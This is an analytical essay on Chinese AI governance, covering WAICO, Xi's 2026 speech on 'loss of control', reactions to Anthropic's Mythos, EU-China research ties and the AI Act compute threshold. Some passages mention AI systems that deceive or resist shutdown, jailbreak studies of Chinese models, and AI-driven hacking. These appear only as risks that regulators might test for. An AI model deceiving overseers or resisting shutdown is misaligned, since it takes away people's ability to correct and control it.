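A year later, on July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement setting up the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Its founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil, according to bne IntelliNews' *Xi positions China to challenge US grip on global AI rules* (2026). The next day, Xi announced an aid package for developing countries. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) lists 5,000 training places over five years, AI cooperation centers with six regional groupings, and an AI-powered weather warning system for 30 countries.

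Little is known about how WAICO will work or who will pay for it. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, Veronika Blablová describes it as mostly a container for things China already does with individual countries. She thinks Chinese norms may spread through infrastructure and AI models rather than documents. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organization, expects influence to come from training officials, setting standards and building networks, and notes that the founders include a European country, Serbia.

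Arcesati explained the Digital Silk Road in a similar way years earlier. She pointed to China's smart-city courses for foreign officials and its wish to shape technical standards as ways for Beijing to spread its approach to governing with digital technology. If she and Blablová are right, the systems that WAICO's members install will matter more than its declarations.

This strategy could win Chinese AI firms users across the developing world and still leave them without the profits to keep up. Huawei and ZTE charged for their equipment, and state loans often financed the sales. The economist Alicia García Herrero points out in the CEIAS collection that open-weight models spread quickly because anyone can run them, which also stops their makers from charging much.

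Outside observers disagree about Beijing's motives. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* (2026), from an Australian think tank, calls Beijing's efforts largely self-serving, aimed at catching up in AI and exporting illiberal values. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China considers WAICO a bid to compete with the United States and draw developing countries to Chinese technology. She finds the offer more attractive than China's earlier, largely unsuccessful attempts at such organizations, but wants a broader range of countries to join before she is convinced.

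### Xi's speech, phrase by phrase

Xi spoke at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026. It was his first time at the annual event, according to the Jamestown Foundation (2026), a US research organization. Arcesati wrote about the speech twice that month. On July 23 she gave her interpretation in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a set of short expert comments from DigiChina, a Stanford University project. MERICS's *Industrial Policy and Technology* page lists her second comment, *Xi addresses China and the world in rare public speech on AI*, dated July 27.

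In December 2025, Arcesati already thought Beijing's concern about AI was widening beyond censorship. She cited three signs: the 2024 Third Plenum, a meeting of the Party's Central Committee; an April 2025 session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership; and version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding Chinese document on AI risks.

The April session is the most useful for judging the 2026 speech because Xi spoke there too. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation from a Georgetown University research center, shows that his main concerns then were achieving Chinese superiority in AI and developing domestic chips and software. But he also called for new laws and monitoring of AI risks. The state magazine Beijing Review reported that he wanted systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response,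 to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable".

Much of what Xi said about risk in Shanghai therefore repeated what he had told the Politburo 15 months earlier. The second of his four points was that AI must be "secure and controllable", in the wording of the official English version, Xi's *Full text* (2026). He again asked for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said that AI must always stay under human control.

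Arcesati calls controllability (可控), which has several possible meanings, a constant theme of Chinese AI policy. In this passage it probably means human control of the technology, since Xi talked about preventing abuse and malicious use and did not mention domestic chips. But he ended the same point by opposing "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which sounds like a complaint about US export controls.

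The word "security" in the official English version is also ambiguous, because the Chinese word 安全 covers both safety and security. The official version has Xi asking how to ensure security when algorithms help make decisions, but another translation, Xi's *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), edited by the newsletter Sinocism, has "safety". English readers therefore can't conclude from the official wording alone that Xi was thinking of hackers or hostile states rather than faulty AI systems.

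Arcesati described Xi's Shanghai speech as his first known mention of "loss of control" (失控) as a risk specific to AI, and found it significant that he made it in public. She thinks the term probably means the risk of AI systems going wrong. In the closing part of the speech, Xi said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He had raised the concern at a Politburo session on January 30, 2026 (CSIS, *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, 2026), but he was then talking about future technologies in general.

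The qualification "first known" matters because Xi may have used the phrase before. Arcesati notes that his most detailed remarks on AI had come in Politburo sessions, of which outsiders saw only summaries. The foreign ministry's summary of the Shanghai speech leaves out the sentence on loss of control. This probably means little, since it also leaves out most of the rest of the closing passage, but anyone relying on the summary would have missed what Arcesati considered the most interesting part.

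She saw another clue in Xi's warning about "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), which she thought could mean that he was more worried about AI systems behaving unpredictably. Inherent risks arise within the technology, and secondary risks follow from it. A government can deal with many secondary risks, such as fraud or fake news, by regulating applications, as China has mostly done, but a flaw in the model itself would affect every application built on it.

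Yet she doubted that China's leaders were worried about alignment as safety researchers abroad understand it, meaning the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. She thought an essay published the day before the speech in the Party's top theory journal pointed to a wider idea of human control, which includes preserving human judgment and power. Western debates put more weight on the danger that a superintelligent system could threaten humanity's survival. Better alignment would not solve the problem of lost human judgment, because a society could lose it even if every AI system did exactly what its users asked.

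Her caution seems right, because the speech fits either view. Xi did not say how people might lose control or what kind of model worried him. He mentioned loss of control in a sentence about oversight and governance, and the phrase could cover both systems that resist shutdown and a technology that spreads faster than officials can regulate it.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group was more impressed. Lu saw a "subtle but meaningful posture shift", because Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it only in passing. This time it was prominent, and Xi had discussed it at a national science conference a few days earlier. Lu thinks this is because Chinese models are now close to the frontier, so safety is no longer a distant problem for Beijing, and a country that wants to lead on AI has to address concerns that others share. AI risk was the second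 of Xi's four points, which supports Lu's view, but he mentioned loss of control near the end, where Lu says such remarks traditionally went.

Lu left open whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic, and noted that China still places only modest requirements on foundation models. Blablová's comment on WAICO gives some reason for doubt about what happens in practice, citing studies that found some leading Chinese models easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards) than comparable Western ones.

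Schaefer expected Xi's speech to mean more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what Chinese developers may release. She based this partly on his call for new laws, monitoring and emergency response, but he had made much the same call in April 2025, which weakens it as evidence of a coming change. She also noted that Xi had reaffirmed his support for open-source AI, since the popularity of Chinese models gives Beijing a rare chance to make other countries depend on its technology.

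These aims could conflict. Arcesati pointed to media reports that China might restrict access to some of its open-source models, and said it was unclear whether the reason was alignment or fear of leaking technology and know-how. If Beijing blocked only foreign users, it would probably be protecting know-how. If it also stopped companies from releasing powerful models at home, safety would be a likelier reason, though control of information would remain another.

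Arcesati proposed watching whether the speech leads to faster technical safety research or tighter control of the industry. It may well lead to both, because regulators who want to test models before release need researchers who know how. The content of those tests would be a better sign of whether officials share the researchers' concern about alignment. Testing for deception or resistance to shutdown would be much stronger evidence of that concern than testing for banned political content.

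### Mythos and talks with Washington

In April 2026, a few months before the speech, the US developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. The model gave Beijing a more immediate reason to worry. Arcesati took part in ChinaFile's discussion *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, published in June 2026, and its comment on Chinese reactions to Mythos is probably hers.

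The comment describes two competing reactions in China. Officials feared for the country's cyber defenses and tried unsuccessfully to get access to the model, but there was also new urgency about building similar offensive tools at home. Chinese security contractors admitted that no one can ever patch every flaw and that they lacked anything comparable for responding to attacks by AI agents. One of them, 360 Security Technology, was already exploring AI for finding and exploiting flaws. Its founder, Zhou Hongyi, said the outcome would depend on who first used agents and computing power to build new offensive and defensive systems.

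The comment therefore argues for talks, because AI-driven attacks could do catastrophic harm to people and companies everywhere, and this should push Beijing and Washington to find at least some common ground. The two governments had taken a first step in May, when they agreed to a dialogue on AI after President Trump visited Beijing (Fortune, 2026). The comment calls the agreement an important signal but questions whether two strategic rivals can agree on even basic safeguards.

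Another contributor to the discussion said that the only earlier round of official AI talks, in Geneva in 2024, achieved little, and that China sent a delegation led by diplomats rather than technical experts. The contributor also said that critics expect Beijing to use new talks to complain about export controls, and that each side would struggle to verify that the other was keeping its promises. But Xi and President Biden agreed in late 2024 that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. The contributor suggested starting with biological weapons, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

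Biology does look like the easier place to start. Neither government wants terrorists to build a biological weapon with a chatbot's help, so both would gain from the same safeguards. In cybersecurity, each wants to defend its own networks and be able to break into the other's, and a model like Mythos helps with both. A limit that made China safer from American hacking would also limit China's own hackers, which may be why China responded to Mythos by asking for access and starting to build an equivalent.

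## What she advises Europe to do

Europe has no part in the AI dialogue between Washington and Beijing, but its scientists often publish with Chinese colleagues. In 2021 Arcesati advised Europe to continue this collaboration under strict ethical guidelines. Two years later she and three MERICS colleagues tried to find out how much of it there was and how much was risky.

### Counting joint research

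For *AI Entanglements*, Arcesati, Chang and colleagues (2023) searched OpenAlex, an open database of academic papers, for AI-related keywords and kept the papers that OpenAlex also classed under artificial intelligence. They counted a paper as joint work if one author gave an affiliation in mainland China or Hong Kong and another gave one in the EU, Britain, Norway or Switzerland. That left 36,951 English-language papers from 2017 to 2022.

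The team assigned corporate labs to the parent company's home country, so Siemens staff in China count as German and Huawei staff in Germany count as Chinese. A paper by Siemens researchers in Beijing and a Chinese university would therefore count as European-Chinese collaboration, even if nobody involved had worked in Europe.

The number of joint papers more than doubled between 2017 and 2021, when they made up about 10 percent of Europe's AI papers and 8 percent of China's English-language ones. British institutions took part in almost half of the joint papers. In 2021, 21 percent of British AI papers had a Chinese co-author, while papers with British co-authors averaged 3 percent of China's English-language output. Arcesati and colleagues thought Britain might be growing dependent on Chinese talent. China also paid for much of the research.

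The most alarming finding is that 16,386 papers have a co-author at a Chinese institution that the military controls or has close ties with. Arcesati and colleagues call this roughly half of the total, though it is closer to 44 percent, and their counts for individual partners add up to only about 14,000. About 10,000 of the papers involve the Seven Sons of National Defense, nominally civilian universities that supply research and staff to China's military and arms industry. The National University of Defense Technology, the military's top university, accounts for 1,081.

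These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how much of all Chinese AI research comes from military-linked universities. If the share is large, European scientists will often work with these universities without either side seeking the other out. Many of the joint papers with them were about medicine or the environment.

To find the worrying cases, the team searched papers for keywords on biometric surveillance, cybersecurity, information operations and other military uses. They checked which of those papers had co-authors at Chinese institutions that posed a higher risk in the same field. In their annex, Arcesati and colleagues list a 2022 paper on using machine learning to identify buildings in aerial or satellite images. One author worked at the Bundeswehr University Munich, which belongs to the German military. Others worked at the Information Engineering University of the People's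 Liberation Army (PLA), then part of the force responsible for cyber, electronic and psychological warfare. Extracting data from such images is a step toward automated targeting, so the German university was helping a potential adversary with a useful skill.

Other entries are less convincing. The annex lists a 2018 paper on classifying fake news, by researchers at Shandong University and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, as work that could aid Chinese information operations. Propagandists might use it to avoid detection, but people trying to detect propaganda need the same methods. The filter can flag a sensitive subject and a risky partner, but someone still has to read the paper to judge the risk.

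Co-authorship data show who publishes with whom, on what subjects and how often, but not who contributed the important ideas or whether the Chinese military used them. The team left out patents, and journal papers tend to underrepresent hardware and corporate research. An affiliation also doesn't indicate nationality. Arcesati and colleagues assumed that many authors at European institutions were Chinese students and researchers, who may take what they learn home whether or not they publish it.

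The team opposed a broad break with China. Most European research is published anyway, and China leads in fields such as computer vision, so a break would make Europe lose knowledge as well as protect it. The same computer vision techniques can help doctors find cancer cells and help police identify members of an ethnic group. Arcesati had recommended export controls in 2021, but by 2023 she and her colleagues doubted that they could do much to limit the transfer of knowledge. EU rules also exempt basic research. The team still suggested considering controls on some specialized AI software and trained models.

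They also suggested more funding for European labs, narrow security screening of staff in sensitive fields, a study of whether to screen European investment in Chinese AI, and a body to advise researchers on Chinese partners. They wanted to avoid both discrimination by nationality and blanket bans on universities that also do a lot of civilian work.

The advisory body is the recommendation with the most direct evidence behind it. iFlytek, which had supplied police in Xinjiang, approached a European speech researcher. A mathematician working on target recognition was about to invite a Chinese scientist who worked on killer drones. Both collaborations fell through because the Europeans listened to security advice. Two anecdotes can't show how many others ignored such advice or never received any, but advice is inexpensive and doesn't restrict harmless research.

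### Talks on frontier AI

Arcesati was more hopeful about cooperation between engineers than between governments. In Pitchers's *Can the EU and its allies cooperate with China on AI safety* (2023), a Euronews article published a week before *AI Entanglements*, she said she was "very optimistic" about exchanges between companies. She thought governments had a harder task, because Beijing used bodies such as the United Nations to legitimize an approach to AI that disregards individual rights when state security is at stake.

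Arcesati hoped Europe could offer an alternative to America's corporate approach to AI and China's state-driven one. In MERICS's podcast *DeepSeek and the upcoming AI Action Summit, with Rebecca Arcesati*, released before the Paris summit of February 2025, she said France could show "a middle way" between the two. In December 2025, she noted that the summit's closing statement had put more weight on innovation than on risk. She was more interested in the launch there of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which its founders presented as China's version of the AI safety institutes in Britain, France and the United States. She thought this showed that China wanted to join global discussions on safety.

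Her fullest proposal for EU-China talks appeared in di Carlo's *EU–China relations at a crossroads, Vol. IV* (2025), a collection of papers from an EU-funded project for European and Chinese think tanks. She considered major agreements out of reach and argued for limited cooperation, mostly among experts.

She sees rivalry between the United States and China as the biggest obstacle. Leading Chinese and Western scientists have discussed catastrophic risks in many Track 2 dialogues, which are talks without government officials. But governments rarely act on what the scientists recommend, because neither power will hold back unless it knows the other will too. Europe can do little about this, since its public institutions mostly regulate systems that American and Chinese companies build.

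EU regulators concentrate on personal data and individual rights, while Chinese regulators have long put more effort into controlling information. Arcesati thinks the AI Plus plan may make Beijing more willing to accept harm to society and the environment. She sees almost no room for joint work against cyberattacks, because several EU members have blamed the Chinese government for attacks on them. She sees more room for talks on keeping nuclear and biological weapons from terrorists.

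Technical cooperation could leak dual-use knowledge, which has both civilian and military uses. If experts from two countries test models together, one side may discover weaknesses in systems the other relies on, or learn methods its military can use. Arcesati expects the European AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI Act, to be wary for this reason. The office also has less money and fewer staff for such work than Britain's AI Security Institute.

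Arcesati criticizes EU institutions for how little they know about China. She writes that misconceptions about Chinese surveillance contributed to the AI Act's ban on social scoring, the practice of rating people by their behavior. She agrees with rejecting practices that endanger human rights, but thinks ignorance turned this rejection into a political barrier to almost any engagement with China on AI, even on subjects where the two sides might agree.

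Arcesati advised European leaders to openly back expert exchanges, which many people now treat as taboo. She recommended that EU regulators hire or train specialists in Chinese AI, study advanced Chinese models and talk to companies such as DeepSeek. She said talks should begin with narrow, low-risk subjects, such as emergency preparedness, funding for safety research, frameworks for testing models and ways to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. She thought the timing was good because Beijing's worries about AI were widening beyond censorship.

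She includes testing among her low-risk subjects, but also in her warning about leaks. Experts could keep test questions and results private and still discuss how to check whether a model helps people make bioweapons. That would be safer but less useful, since the details that make a test good are often the ones a government wants to keep secret.

Political backing from European governments could also make participants speak less freely. Arcesati likes expert channels because they are less political than official ones, and the Chinese government already tightly controls scientific exchanges. She seems to think European backing is worth the risk, because talks that no government supports are unlikely to change anything.

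Exchanges between China and the United States support her on both points. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes a March 2026 meeting at which researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum and Chinese scholars compared rules for frontier models. Experts had kept talking through a political freeze, but their talks had not ended it, and the two governments were still not coordinating on regulation, standards or enforcement.

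### DeepSeek R1 and the AI Act

Arcesati used DeepSeek's R1 as an example of what European regulators could miss. Security firms had found the model easy to attack and manipulate, but she wrote that its "size" was below the AI Act's threshold for models that pose "systemic risk", a category with extra obligations.

The threshold measures computation. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computers perform. The usual way to estimate this is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data, and then by six. The six is there because, for each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to run the model and four to work out how to adjust it.

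DeepSeek (2024) gives the figures for V3, the model on which R1 is based. V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about a third of the threshold. The same rule gives 7.5 × 10^22 operations for a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which matches one of the Commission's own examples, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

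So Arcesati was right that R1 fell below the threshold, but the reason was that only some of its 671 billion parameters were active for each token, not its size. If all of them had been active, training would have taken about 6 × 10^25 operations, six times the threshold. The law counts cumulative computation, so it includes the extra training that turned V3 into R1, but that training would have had to use twice as much computation as V3 to push R1 over the threshold.

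The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The European Commission's *Recital 111* explains that this is for models whose capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold. The criteria, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the number of parameters, so size does matter at this stage. The Commission must also update the threshold when necessary, for example when better algorithms let developers do more with less computation.

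Arcesati acknowledged that the Act has some flexibility. The legal gap is smaller than her example suggests, but a practical one may remain, because officials can designate a model only if they know what it can do. This is a good argument for the specialists she wants. The security flaws are a weaker argument, since a model can be easy to manipulate without being especially powerful. Article 51 classifies models by their capabilities, whatever people use them for, which fits poorly with her statement that European AI law focuses on applications.

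### Other views on cooperation

In di Carlo's volume, the Center for China and Globalization (CCG), a Beijing think tank, takes a different approach. It uses the video app TikTok to argue that governments apply digital rules selectively. CCG argues that opaque algorithms are a problem on all the big platforms, so regulators should hold companies of every nationality to the same standards. It proposes independent audits that do not reveal source code, mutual recognition of data protection rules, and possibly a new council under the United Nations.

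Arcesati agrees with part of this. The AI Act's threshold already ignores nationality, and her objections to blanket bans come from a similar concern about fairness. But she thinks a company's home government matters. An audit can establish what an algorithm does now, but it can't rule out that Beijing will later order the company to change it. Applying CCG's principle consistently would also be awkward for China, whose own rules help keep Western AI models out of its market.

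Tom Abram, a researcher at France's Foundation for Strategic Research, is closer to Arcesati but more optimistic. In the ISDP interview *Why we should cooperate with China on AI regulation* (2026), he says AI governance should become an area of cooperation with China, as climate change has been. Like her, he favors targeted talks and names many of the same obstacles. He adds that Europeans disagree among themselves about whether AI needs more regulation.

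Abram thinks the EU could also learn from Chinese rules, especially on labelling deepfakes and registering algorithms. Arcesati and Chang made a similar point about labelling in 2023. The registry would be harder to copy because it focuses on services that can sway the public, which reflects the Party's priorities. Abram accepts that Europe would need a different version. He says less than Arcesati about technology leaks. That may explain some of his optimism, since labelling rules reveal no secrets, whereas model tests might.

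Dragoș Tudorache, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, told Pitchers that democracies should first agree among themselves and then talk to China about the bigger risks. That order was reasonable in 2023, but it has become less practical as EU-US relations have worsened, because Europe could wait a long time for a common Western position.

### De-risking in 2026

Arcesati's latest advice to Europe is about the technology it buys. Bartsch and Wessling's *Fragmented Europe* (2026), a report by a network of European think tanks, describes EU policy as a shift toward de-risking, which means reducing dangerous dependence on China without ending economic ties. It finds that the EU's implementation of this policy lacks cohesion. Arcesati's chapter *EU* (2026) explains why de-risking is so hard to carry out.

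The EU has gone further on research security than she and her colleagues suggested in 2023, shutting Chinese entities out of large parts of Horizon Europe, its main research program. Arcesati cites this as a sign of the new approach but doesn't say whether she thinks it is proportionate. The exclusion probably affects only a small part of the joint work counted in *AI Entanglements*. The report's annex found just 49 EU-funded AI-related projects with Chinese partners, and most joint papers came from personal contacts rather than formal partnerships.

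In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, alleging that its chief executive had improperly transferred assets. Beijing responded by blocking shipments from Nexperia's plants in China. The company sent 70 to 80 percent of its wafers there for processing, testing and packaging, so European car production soon suffered. Governments had long considered these simple, older types of chip unimportant. Arcesati cites a forecast that Europe's annual supply will fall 12.7 million wafers short of demand by 2030, and that planned factories will cover less than half the gap.

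Europe wants Chinese battery technology. Chinese companies make 65 percent of the world's lithium-ion batteries, and several are building plants in Europe. Brussels and some national governments are considering making them share technology in return. But Beijing requires export licenses for several battery technologies and added more in July 2025, so even if a company agreed to share its technology, a European government could still need China's permission to benefit.

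More than 80 percent of Europe's solar inverters, which connect panels to the grid, come from China, and suppliers need remote access to maintain them. Reports of undisclosed communication devices in some inverters have raised fears of sabotage. Arcesati writes that Lithuania banned Chinese inverters in 2023, but the headline of the November 2024 article she cites describes a ban on remote Chinese access. The narrower ban may be the better model for other countries, because blocking access costs much less than replacing the equipment.

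Arcesati still supports de-risking, but she doubts that Europe will pay for it. Governments are spending more on defense, and some avoid naming Chinese suppliers as a risk because they fear damaging relations with Beijing. China's market and fast innovation attract European companies, even though its push for self-reliance is hurting European industry.

The Trump administration has made all this harder. Washington used to press Europeans to treat Chinese technology as a threat, but now it threatens them with tariffs while making concessions to Beijing on technology. Europeans have also begun to question their dependence on American chip designers and cloud companies. Arcesati expects these tensions to make de-risking slower and more expensive, but not to change most European governments' view of the risks from China. The officials she spoke to in Brussels were more worried about whether the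 EU could act quickly enough.
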